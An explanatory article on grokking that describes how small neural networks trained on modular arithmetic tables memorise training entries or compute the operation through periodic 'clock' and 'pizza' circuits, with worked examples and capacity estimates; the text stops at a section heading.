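# Memorising and generalising solutions in overparameterised networks trained on modular arithmetic and other finite operations

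## What do memorising and generalising mean when the whole task is a finite table?

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on a finite set of numbers that wraps around, as the hours do on a clock face, where 11 + 2 = 1. Addition modulo p takes two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, adds them, and keeps the remainder after division by p. Each input has p possible values, so the whole operation fits in a table with p² entries. Since 2022, researchers have trained neural networks on parts of such tables to study how networks in general fit their training data. A network with enough weights, or adjustable numbers, can store its training examples one at a time or compute the rule that produced them, and both methods give the same answers on those examples.

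In each experiment, researchers fix p, often at 97 or 113, split the p² table entries at random, train the network on one part and hold back the rest. The training fraction α is the share of entries used for training, and held-out accuracy is the share of the remaining entries that the network gets right. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), p is 97, so the table has 9,409 entries. Training uses 1,882 of them (α = 0.2), leaving 7,527 for the test.

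### The network and its training

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) uses a very small network to learn modular arithmetic. Each input number becomes a one-hot vector, a list of p values that are all 0 except for a 1 at that number's position. A pair (n, m) becomes a list of 2p values with two 1s. This encoding doesn't indicate that 3 lies between 2 and 4.

The first of the two layers has N hidden units, where N is the network's width. Each unit multiplies the 2p inputs by its own 2p weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Gromov's simplest version squares the sum; a common alternative is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Only two inputs are nonzero, so each sum is one weight for n plus one weight for m. The second layer combines the N hidden values into p scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's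 prediction is the answer with the highest logit, and the margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest logit of a wrong answer.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the logits on the training entries are from the right answers. Gromov used squared error, but most work on these tables uses cross-entropy, which converts the logits into probabilities and averages −log(probability of the right answer) over the training entries. Gradient descent works out how the loss L would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it. Weight decay adds a steady pull towards zero. With a step size η and a decay strength λ, one step changes each weight w to

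(1 − ηλ) w − η ∂L/∂w.

The pull acts against the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of squares of all the weights.

The weights usually keep changing after the network gets every training entry right, because the loss can still fall. An entry counts as correct as soon as its margin is positive, however small. As Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, a network with perfect training accuracy can therefore still have any cross-entropy between zero and log p, the loss of a uniform guess. At p = 97, log p is about 4.57.

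A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than training examples. Gromov's network, with N hidden units, has 2pN weights in its first layer and pN in its second, for a total of 3pN, while the table has p² entries. The two numbers are equal when N = p/3. At p = 97, 33 hidden units are enough to give the network more weights than the table has entries, and 500 hidden units give it 145,500 weights, more than fifteen per entry.

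The count is only a rule of thumb. A network with p = 5 and a single hidden unit has 15 weights, but it cannot fit 15 entries of the table. Its one hidden value is never negative and scales all five logits by the same factor, so the same answer has the highest logit for every input that produces a nonzero value. Information is a better measure. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) on random labels and estimated that they store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the table for division modulo 97, treated as random labels, contains about 31,000 bits, so such a transformer would need about 39,000 parameters to store it entry by entry.

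### Fifteen entries out of twenty-five

When a network has that much room, the training entries no longer fix what it predicts elsewhere. Addition modulo 5 is small enough to show how much they leave open. Suppose training uses 15 of the 25 entries, so that α = 0.6, and the dots mark the ten that the experimenter holds back:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | · | 2 | · | 4 |
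| **1** | · | 2 | 3 | · | 0 |
| **2** | · | 3 | · | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | · | 1 | · |
| **4** | 4 | · | 1 | 2 | · |

Each dot could stand for any of five answers, so 5^10 = 9,765,625 complete tables agree with the fifteen visible entries. Exactly one is the addition table. A network that reproduces any of these tables has 100% training accuracy, and networks that reproduce different tables can have the same training loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes this point with a similar example. The tables differ only in the ten held-out entries. A completion picked at random gets two of the ten right on average, and about 97% of completions get four or fewer right. At p = 97 with a fifth of the table visible, the number of completions has 14,955 digits.

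A person who knew that every symbol occurs once in each row and once in each column could fill in the ten dots without thinking of addition. Mathematicians call a table with this property a Latin square. The top row lacks 1 and 3, and the column headed 3 already has a 1, so the 1 must go in the column headed 1 and the 3 in the column headed 3. Continuing this elimination leaves only one way to complete the table, which is addition. But the fifteen training entries don't include the rule about rows and columns, and they fit 9,765,624 other completions just as well. If we treat every completion as equally likely to be correct, every method of filling in the dots gets exactly two out of ten right on average.

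So if a network beats that score on addition, the improvement must come from the architecture, the starting weights, or the way training moves through the possible weights, rather than from the training entries. Even a strong preference for small weights need not determine the unseen entries. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, consider all the networks that fit the visible entries with a set margin at the smallest possible parameter norm. There can be many such networks, and they may still fill in the rest of the table differently.

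### Two kinds of solution

A memorising solution is a set of weights that gives the right answer on every training entry without computing the operation, so it gets most unseen entries wrong. A generalising solution computes the operation, so it is also right on unseen entries. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, distinguish the two by their loss. Both match the true function on the training data, but a memorising solution has a far higher loss over the full set of inputs.

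The simplest memoriser is a lookup table. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes one for p = 113 that stores the right answer for 3,830 training entries and returns a logit of zero for everything else. On the 8,939 held-out entries all its logits tie, and the tie-break always picks 0. On one split this was right for 79 entries, or 0.88%, which is the rate expected from random guessing (1 in 113). Trained networks store entries less neatly, and those that compute the sum tend to use periodic functions of the inputs, but the two kinds still differ in whether they get unseen entries right. Some networks get many but not all of the unseen entries right, and for these, held-out accuracy alone does not establish what the weights compute.

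Photographs and text rarely allow such a clean division, because nobody can write down the true function from photographs to labels, and some of the labels are wrong. In a modular table, every entry has a known answer and there is no noise. The held-out entries are also drawn at random from the same table as the training entries, so a failure on them cannot come from a change in the kind of input.

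A network that stored its training photographs and labelled new ones by similarity would get many of them right, because a slightly blurred photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. With images, then, storing examples also gives some generalisation. The same method fails when the table is a Latin square, in which no answer repeats within a row or column. With one-hot inputs, the nearest neighbours of the pair (a, b) are the pairs that share a or b with it, at a distance of √2, while all other pairs are at a distance of 2. These neighbours are in the same row or column as (a, b), so copying the answer from one of them is always wrong, which is worse than guessing.

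A further difficulty with text, noted in *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), is that when a language model adds two numbers correctly, the output does not show whether it stored the sum or worked it out. The paper therefore measures memorisation indirectly, by how much more the model shortens the description of a particular example than a reference model that captures the general pattern can. In a table, the experimenter knows exactly which entries the network trained on. If only one entry modulo 5 is missing, a memoriser still has a one in five chance of guessing it, but the chance of guessing ten missing entries correctly is 1 in 9,765,625.

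The cleanness has a price, since hardly anything that people use neural networks for looks like a modular table. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*

### The first observation

This line of work began partly by accident. A team at OpenAI led by Alethea Power was training small transformers on modular arithmetic. As expected, the networks reached near-zero training loss but failed on unseen entries. Then, according to Quanta Magazine, a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop one of the runs. By the time the others noticed, the network was giving correct answers on entries outside its training set.

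Power, Burda and colleagues published the result as *Grokking* in January 2022. Their tasks included addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, and multiplication in S5, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. They represented each number or permutation as a separate symbol with no internal structure, and compared the task to solving a Sudoku. The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, excluding those that encode the symbols. By Song and Ye's estimate, that is about ten times as many as it takes to store half of a table modulo 97.

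Their best-known run is on division. Without division by zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely rose above chance before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this grokking, after Robert Heinlein's science fiction word for understanding something completely. The term now means any rise in held-out accuracy long after training accuracy has reached about 100%, and the training time in between is called the delay.

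That run was deliberately extreme, to show how late the rise can come. It used no weight decay and was allowed ten times the usual number of steps. Most of the other runs had strong weight decay and a limit of 100,000 steps. Long delays were typical when the training fraction was barely large enough for the network to generalise within the limit. With more training data, the training and held-out curves were much closer together.

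The S5 results show most clearly how steeply the delay grows. Between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over the five points. The time to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout and, if anything, fell. Over a range of training fractions, final accuracy stayed at 100% and only the time needed to reach it grew, whereas less data ordinarily leaves a network worse at the end of training.

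Power and colleagues also tested whether the network could memorise arbitrary answers. They gave up to 3,000 training equations wrong answers, taken at random from other equations. Every run still reached 100% training accuracy, at about the same point in training. A network that can memorise thousands of arbitrary answers could have memorised the whole training set. Yet up to about 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on held-out accuracy.

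Gromov trained the two-layer network on 49% of the modular addition table, using plain gradient descent and squared error, and got the same delayed jump. The effect therefore doesn't require a transformer or weight decay.

### What needs explaining

The network that eventually divides correctly modulo 97 trains on the same entries at step 1,000 as at step 1,000,000, so new data cannot explain why it memorises first and generalises later. Memorising does not always come first, since Song and Ye found that some of their smaller transformers generalised without delay, although they estimated that these models had ample capacity to store the training set.

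The memorising solution does not always last, which is just as odd. At 100% training accuracy there are no mistakes left to correct, so something else must move the weights towards a different solution. Weight decay may be part of the answer, since on S5 it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried, but the division run used none, and neither did Gromov's. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that a network contains both a memorising and a generalising mechanism, and that training gradually shifts strength from the first to the second. Bertolotti and Cazzola review eleven proposed explanations for the delay and the rise, and conclude that no single one covers all the observations.

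Whether a network generalises to unseen entries clearly depends on both the training fraction and the table itself. There are p^(p²) ways to fill a p × p table with p symbols, and Gromov remarks that grokking is impossible on the overwhelming majority of these tables, because their entries follow no pattern that could carry over to unseen ones. A network can also fail to generalise when the table has a short formula. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' transformer fitted its training entries but never generalised within the step limit, even with 95% of the table to train on.

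## How can a network store every training example without learning the operation?

A large enough network can fit the training entries of any table, even one full of random answers. Choosing the weights by hand is the easiest way to see how.

### One hidden unit for each entry

Take a two-layer network with one-hot inputs and ReLU units, and give it one hidden unit for each training pair. The unit for (a, b) has a weight of +1 on a in the first position, +1 on b in the second position, and −1 on each of the other 2p − 2 inputs. Every pair of numbers switches on exactly two inputs, so the unit adds up two of these weights. If m of the two numbers match the unit's own pair, position by position, the sum is

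m − (2 − m) = 2m − 2.

The result is 2 for the unit's own pair, 0 if only one number matches, and −2 if neither does. ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, so the unit fires (has a value above zero) only for its own pair. The unit's output weight is ½ for the logit of the stored answer and 0 for every other logit.

Three entries of addition modulo 5 are enough to illustrate this: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 1 and 4 + 0 = 4. The network has three hidden units, one for each entry. The unit for (1, 2), for example, has the weights −1, +1, −1, −1, −1 for the first number and −1, −1, +1, −1, −1 for the second. The middle columns below show each unit's sum before ReLU.

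| Input | Unit for (1, 2) | Unit for (3, 3) | Unit for (4, 0) | Logits for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| (3, 3) | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| (4, 0) | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| (1, 3), unseen | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The network gets its three training entries right. The pair (1, 3) shares its first number with one stored pair and its second with another, but a single match only brings a unit up to 0, so all five logits are equal even though the right answer is 4. The same happens on the other 21 unseen pairs, and the tie-break decides the prediction. Zhao describes memorising solutions in general as having little reusable structure, and this one has none, since the unit for (1, 2) contributes nothing to any other pair.

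A low training loss does not show that the network has learned the operation. Raising the output weights from ½ to 5 gives each stored answer a logit of 10 and lowers the cross-entropy on the training entries from about 0.90 to 0.0002. The cross-entropy on the unseen entries stays at log 5, about 1.61, however large the output weights become.

The network can store wrong answers just as easily. If the training set labels 3 + 3 as 0 instead of 1, the network can fit that label by moving the output weight of the unit for (3, 3) from the logit of 1 to the logit of 0. The weight keeps its size, so the parameter norm and the training loss stay the same. The hidden layer depends only on which pairs are in the training set, and the answers affect only the output weights.

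Gu and colleagues use a close variant to prove that a network with one hidden unit per table entry can fit any table. Each unit subtracts 3/2 from the number of matches, which gives ½ for its own pair and a negative number for every other pair.

Both versions rely on ReLU to discard negative sums. Gromov's simplest network squares every sum instead, so a pair that differs in both inputs would turn −2 into 4, the same value as the unit's own pair. A squaring network can still store any table with a few more units. If a unit has weights of +1 on a and b and 0 elsewhere, it outputs 4 for its own pair, 1 for pairs with one match and 0 for the rest. An extra unit for each row and each column of the table can then cancel the 1s.

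### The memorisers that training finds

A network needs fewer than one unit per entry to memorise a table. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) describes a much smaller memoriser, which Eric Baum devised in 1988 for points in d dimensions with two possible labels. Two hidden units can pick out a thin slice of space around a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, and a hyperplane can pass through d chosen points at once. Every two units can therefore fit d examples of the rarer label, and about n/d units are enough for n examples. Baum's argument requires that no hyperplane contain more than d of the points. One-hot pairs don't meet this condition, because all the pairs whose first number isn't 3 lie on one hyperplane, so the count does not apply directly to tables.

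Trained networks, however, can fit their training entries with far fewer hidden units than entries. Gu and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden units on randomly generated Latin squares of order 97. All 24 runs fitted their 2,823 training entries, more than five for every hidden unit. Many of the units must therefore respond to several training pairs, and the network produces the right answer to an entry by summing the contributions of many units.

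*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows this spreading on a simpler task. The researchers trained a network to determine whether the first three digits in a sequence of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. While the network was memorising its 1,200 training sequences, it had large weights on all thirty digits. Memorising only requires telling the training sequences apart, and the last 27 digits help with that even though they don't affect the answer.

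It is harder to say which weights store the answers when a network is trained on an addition table, because a network that has only just fitted its training entries may already contain part of the operation. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that the weights of ReLU networks with one hidden layer held enough of the periodic structure of modular addition, even at the memorising stage, to recover the generalising solution almost completely. Low held-out accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network contains only stored answers.

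Training on random labels removes this ambiguity, because there is no operation to find, so a network can fit the labels only by storing them. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compared networks that had memorised the same random labels for the same images, and found that their outputs on new images differed substantially depending on their starting weights. The stored labels alone therefore do not determine a trained network's outputs on new inputs. The hand-built network gives a tie on every unseen pair, whereas a trained one usually gives a definite answer, which may differ between runs.

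Random labels are an imperfect substitute for memorised sums, because the same answer can occur several times in one row of a random table, which never happens in a Latin square. When an answer repeats, one change to the weights for that row's number can improve the predictions for several entries at once. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) links these repeats to a faster fall in the loss on randomly labelled entries early in training.

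Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, looked for the stored labels in the network's weights. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. Each hidden unit has 113 weights for the first number, which can be written as a sum of waves of the form cos(2πkn/113 + φ), where the frequency k is the number of times the wave repeats over the inputs and φ shifts it sideways. Liu and Lu made two copies of the network, one keeping only each unit's strongest frequency and the other keeping the rest. The second copy still reproduced most of the wrong answers but performed poorly on unseen entries.

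In a similar test on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the last layer reduced the share of wrong training answers that it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%, while its accuracy on the correct training answers fell only to 98.1%. The wrong answers seem to depend much more than the correct ones on many small irregularities in the weights.

Deleting a hidden unit from the hand-built network erases one entry and leaves the others intact. Liu and Lu removed whole units from their trained two-layer networks, hoping to discard the wrong answers and keep the sums. This raised held-out accuracy far less than removing the weaker frequencies from every unit did. They concluded that the same units help both to store labels and to compute the operation.

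### Worse than guessing

Trained networks that memorise can score far below guessing on unseen pairs, whereas a tie on every unseen pair would be no worse than guessing. In each of Gu and colleagues' 24 runs on random Latin squares, guessing would get about 68 of the 6,586 held-out entries right. The median run got 3 right, and the best got 9. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiments on addition modulo 31, networks that had fitted every training pair scored zero on the held-out pairs before they began to generalise, while guessing would score 3.2%. Wang and colleagues also recorded zero in a run that trained on 80% of the table without weight decay, with a tenth of the training answers random.

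Gu and colleagues note that copying an answer from the same row or column of a Latin square always fails. A small change to the hand-built network shows how a memoriser comes to copy in this way. If the weights of −1 are weakened to −½, each unit's sum is still 2 for its own pair, but a pair with one match now gives 1 − ½ = ½ instead of 0, so the unit also fires weakly for the other pairs in its row and column.

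The network still gets every training entry right. At a training entry, the right answer gets the full 2 from the entry's own unit. A wrong answer occurs at most once elsewhere in the row and once elsewhere in the column, so it gets at most ½ + ½ = 1. The output weights halve all these numbers, which doesn't change their order.

At an unseen entry, the right answer gets 0, because in a Latin square it appears nowhere else in that row or column, while every answer stored for the same row or column gets at least ½. The network is therefore wrong on every unseen entry that shares a row or column with a training entry, and in practice its held-out accuracy is exactly zero. In the three-entry example, the pair (1, 3) now produces equal positive logits for 3, from its row, and 1, from its column, while the logit for the right answer, 4, stays at 0. The loss on the unseen entries also rises above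 log p, and larger output weights increase it further.

Trained networks don't have such neat weights, but their architecture gives them the same tendency. Each hidden unit adds one weight for the first number to one for the second, so two pairs in the same row share one of the two terms in every unit's sum. Unless training arranges the weights to prevent it, what the network stores for one pair will partly carry over to the other.

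No answer repeats within a row or column of the table. When 30% of a 97-by-97 table is visible, this rule excludes on average about half of the 97 answers for an unseen entry, so a guess among the rest would be right about twice as often as a blind guess. A network that scores below chance has therefore not learned the rule. Networks that memorise their training examples tend to give answers that the rule excludes.

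### Counting storage in bits

Since trained networks share hidden units between entries, storage is easier to count in bits. Picking out one of V equally likely labels takes log₂(V) bits (3 bits for one of eight labels, for instance), so n random labels carry

n · log₂(V) bits.

Song and Ye obtained their figure of 0.785 bits per parameter by adapting a method of Morris and colleagues. They trained each transformer on random inputs with random labels, then measured the probability q that it gave to each correct label. Each example counts as log₂(V) + log₂(q) bits of storage. This is the full log₂(V) if the network is certain of the correct label, one bit less if it gives that label a probability of ½, zero if it does no better than a uniform guess, and negative if it is confident in a wrong label.

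They repeated this for six network sizes, from about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, and eight datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 examples. For each size, they took the largest amount the network stored on any dataset. These maxima lay close to a straight line when plotted against the number of parameters. The figure of 0.785 is the slope of that line, with a 95% interval from 0.766 to 0.825.

Division modulo 113 shows what the figure means for a table. Leaving out division by zero, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 entries, and half of them make 6,328 training examples. The transformer chooses its output from 115 symbols, because its vocabulary also includes the division sign and the equals sign. Storing the answers as if they were random therefore takes

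6,328 × log₂(115) ≈ 6,328 × 6.845 ≈ 43,300 bits.

At 0.785 bits per parameter, that requires about 55,000 parameters. Song and Ye's architecture has about that many when it represents each symbol by a list of 38 numbers. The hand-built lookup network would need 6,328 hidden units with 339 weights each, or about 2.1 million weights. It would store 0.02 bits per weight, roughly a fortieth of the transformers' figure.

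The estimate of 55,000 is rough because it assumes the straight line continues well past the largest network whose capacity Song and Ye measured. The slope also reflects one way of training, with strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Both tend to make memorising harder, so the same transformers might store more under other settings.

Storing the answers one by one, without using the short rule that produces them all, takes 43,300 bits. Song and Ye found that at p = 113 the smallest transformers to get nearly all training and unseen entries right had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters. If the capacity estimate holds, these networks were too small to have stored the whole training set as a list.

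### Labels that no amount of width can store

Some networks cannot memorise certain tables, however large the networks are. Pearce and colleagues' network for addition modulo 67 uses the same first-layer weights for both inputs. If w(n) is a hidden unit's weight for the number n, the unit receives w(a) + w(b) for the pair (a, b) and w(b) + w(a) for the pair (b, a). These sums are equal, so the network produces the same logits for both pairs and cannot memorise a table that gives them different answers.

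This does no harm for addition, because a + b = b + a. But for subtraction with odd p, a − b and b − a differ modulo p whenever a and b do, so a network of this kind can neither store the subtraction table nor compute it.

Liu and Lu tested the limit with wrong labels on addition. A network with the same weights for both inputs could not fit labels drawn independently for (a, b) and (b, a). When both orders had the same wrong label, the network fitted all the labels once it was wide enough. If every label is random and half the table is in the training set, about half of the training entries also have their mirror image in it, almost always with a different label. The network can get only one of the two right, so its training accuracy cannot rise much above 75%.

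On addition, the same symmetry raises a memoriser's held-out accuracy. If (a, b) is in the training set and (b, a) is not, storing the first also gives the right answer for the second. With a random split, this applies to a fraction of about α of the held-out entries. At α = 0.5, a network of this kind could reach about 50% held-out accuracy from stored answers alone. Experimenters can rule this out by keeping both orders of each pair on the same side of the split.

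## What does a network compute once it has captured the operation?

On a clock, adding hours means turning the hand, and the same method works for any modulus p. The numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced equally round a circle, with n at the angle 2πn/p. Angles that differ by a full turn point in the same direction, just as numbers that differ by p are equal modulo p. Adding the angles of a and b therefore gives the angle of a + b modulo p, with no separate step for the wrap-round.

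A network can represent a position on the circle by its two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. As n runs from 0 to p − 1, each coordinate traces a wave. Consecutive numbers can also be placed k positions apart, with n at the angle 2πkn/p, so the wave repeats k times. If p is prime, every frequency k from 1 to p − 1 gives each number its own position, in a different order. The frequencies k and p − k have the same cosine, so only (p − 1)/2 of them are essentially different, or 48 when p = 97.

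### Gromov's weights

Gromov found a set of weights that performs modular addition in the two-layer network with squaring units. Each hidden unit has a frequency k and three phases, φ1, φ2 and φ3, which shift its waves sideways. Its weights are

- cos(2πkn/p + φ1) for the first number n,
- cos(2πkm/p + φ2) for the second number m,
- cos(2πkq/p + φ3) for the logit of the answer q.

Call these three angles A, B and C. The unit adds cos A and cos B and squares the result:

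(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Squaring produces cos(A + B), a wave in n + m. The output weight multiplies every term by cos C, and a product of two cosines equals a sum of two: cos X cos Y = ½ cos(X − Y) + ½ cos(X + Y). The unit's contribution to the logit of q is therefore a sum of nine waves. The right-hand column shows the phase of each wave if φ3 = φ1 + φ2.

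| Wave | Phase |
|---|---|
| cos C | φ1 + φ2 |
| ¼ cos(2A − C) | φ1 − φ2 |
| ¼ cos(2A + C) | 3φ1 + φ2 |
| ¼ cos(2B − C) | φ2 − φ1 |
| ¼ cos(2B + C) | φ1 + 3φ2 |
| **½ cos(A + B − C)** | **0** |
| ½ cos(A + B + C) | 2φ1 + 2φ2 |
| ½ cos(A − B − C) | −2φ2 |
| ½ cos(A − B + C) | 2φ1 |

Only the wave in bold has lost its phase. Written out, it is

½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p).

At the right answer, n + m − q is a multiple of p, so this wave equals ½ in every unit, whatever the frequency. At a wrong answer, waves of different frequencies are at different points in their cycles and mostly cancel. For odd p, summing cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p) over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 at the right answer and −½ at every wrong one.

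The other eight waves still depend on φ1 and φ2, which Gromov draws at random for each unit, so each wave is positive as often as negative. With N units, the bold waves add up to N/2 at the right answer, while the rest add up to something on the order of √N. At N = 500, these sums are 250 and about 22. Extra width adds more copies of each frequency with different phases, which makes the other waves cancel more reliably, but it adds no new kind of feature.

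If the phases were all zero, the network would answer 0 to every sum. Every unit's output weight would be largest at q = 0, and the squared values that multiply those weights are never negative.

The derivation also works if n² and m² replace n and m in the input weights, and the network then computes n² + m² modulo p.

### Twelve hidden units for addition modulo 5

With well-chosen phases, the unwanted waves cancel exactly and a small network is enough. One such choice gives each frequency six units, with φ1 = 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°, φ2 = 4φ1 and φ3 = 5φ1. Apart from its sign, each unwanted phase is then 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 or 13 times φ1. None of these numbers is divisible by 6, so the six copies of each unwanted wave add up to zero.

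For p = 5 there are two frequencies and so twelve units. Take the input (1, 3), whose answer is 4. At frequency 1, the numbers sit 72° apart, so 1 is at 72° and 3 is at 216°. The six units with this frequency give:

| φ1 | φ2 | φ3 | Sum | Square | Added to the logit of 4 | Added to the logit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | −0.500 | 0.250 | 0.077 | 0.250 |
| 60° | 240° | 300° | −0.774 | 0.599 | −0.401 | 0.299 |
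| 120° | 120° | 240° | −0.065 | 0.004 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| 180° | 0° | 180° | −1.118 | 1.250 | −0.386 | −1.250 |
| 240° | 240° | 120° | 0.565 | 0.319 | 0.213 | −0.159 |
| 300° | 120° | 60° | 1.892 | 3.579 | 3.500 | 1.789 |

No single row reveals the answer, and three of the six units lower the logit of 4. But the column for 4 adds up to 3, apart from rounding, which is six times the ½ from the bold wave. The column for 0 adds up to 0.93, which is 3 cos(288°), again the bold wave alone. Repeating this for the other answers and for frequency 2 gives all the logits:

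| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.93 | −2.43 | −2.43 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Frequency 2 | −2.43 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −2.43 | 3 |
| Logit | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 6 |

All 25 inputs produce the same pattern of outputs, with 6 for the right answer and −1.5 for each of the others. The same six phases work for any odd p, with 3(p − 1) units. At p = 97 that is 288 units, while a lookup network with one unit per table entry would need 9,409. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives another exact construction with 8p units, in which no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.

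A network with the same input weights for both numbers, like the one Pearce and colleagues trained, cannot cancel all the unwanted waves. In every unit φ1 = φ2, so the phase φ1 − φ2 is zero, and the waves ¼ cos(2A − C) and ¼ cos(2B − C) also add up, producing false peaks at q = 2n and q = 2m. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated that these peaks are half as high as the true one when all frequencies take part equally. The network still answers correctly, but with a smaller margin.

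### Five frequencies in a transformer

Trained transformers produce logits of the same form from far fewer frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that they had trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. The transformer first turns each number into an embedding, a list of 128 learned values. An attention layer then combines information from the two numbers, a layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result, and the output weights turn it into logits.

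For a frequency k, write w = 2πk/113. The embeddings of a and b contain cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention layer and the hidden units then combine them according to two schoolbook identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The output weights for a candidate answer c contain cos(wc) and sin(wc), and a third identity completes the calculation:

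cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The logit of c is the sum of this last expression over the frequencies the network uses. This transformer used five of the 56 frequencies available at p = 113: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. The right answer would score 1, and its neighbours on the circle would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. If the five frequencies above have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, score 2.59. The gap widens from 0.0015 to 2.41.

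Nanda and colleagues checked that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. When they replaced the logits with this sum, the held-out loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula leaves out was mostly noise. When they instead removed the hidden layer's output at the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than a uniform guess (log 113, or about 4.73). Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

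McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a few frequencies are enough in general to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. If frequencies are chosen at random and weighted equally, four of them at p = 113 have at least an even chance of making the right answer's logit exceed every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value. At p = 1,000,000, twelve are enough. The number grows with the logarithm of p, as did the number of frequencies they counted in trained networks, except in the network with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer, which used all the frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number sharply.

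### The clock and the pizza

The transformer's calculation contains products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). A ReLU layer cannot multiply directly, but attention can, because the weight it gives to one number can depend on the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention so that both numbers always had the same weight. These networks could only add the two embeddings before the ReLU layer.

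Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives their midpoint, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, and the slice that contains the midpoint determines the answer. Zhong and colleagues named this method Pizza, and called the method with products Clock. The Pizza logits are

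|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The method's weakness is the first factor, which is close to zero when a and b lie almost opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies mostly solves this problem, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a fixed-attention network only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the table right, and with three it got 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention got the whole table right with three circles.

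In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in the logits of each isolated circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. But a network without attention doesn't have to use Pizza. Gromov's squaring units multiply the two inputs, and when the unwanted waves cancel, the network produces Clock logits, which don't depend on a − b.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods follow one plan, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine a number modulo 91. If they are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to an evenly spaced set, and the two sets share one member. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a wave still favours the candidates near its peaks. A wave of another frequency favours a different set,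 and only the right answer is at a peak of every wave. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers. The plan covers so many networks partly because it doesn't specify how they multiply, which is where Clock and Pizza differ.

### Why the largest margin calls for waves

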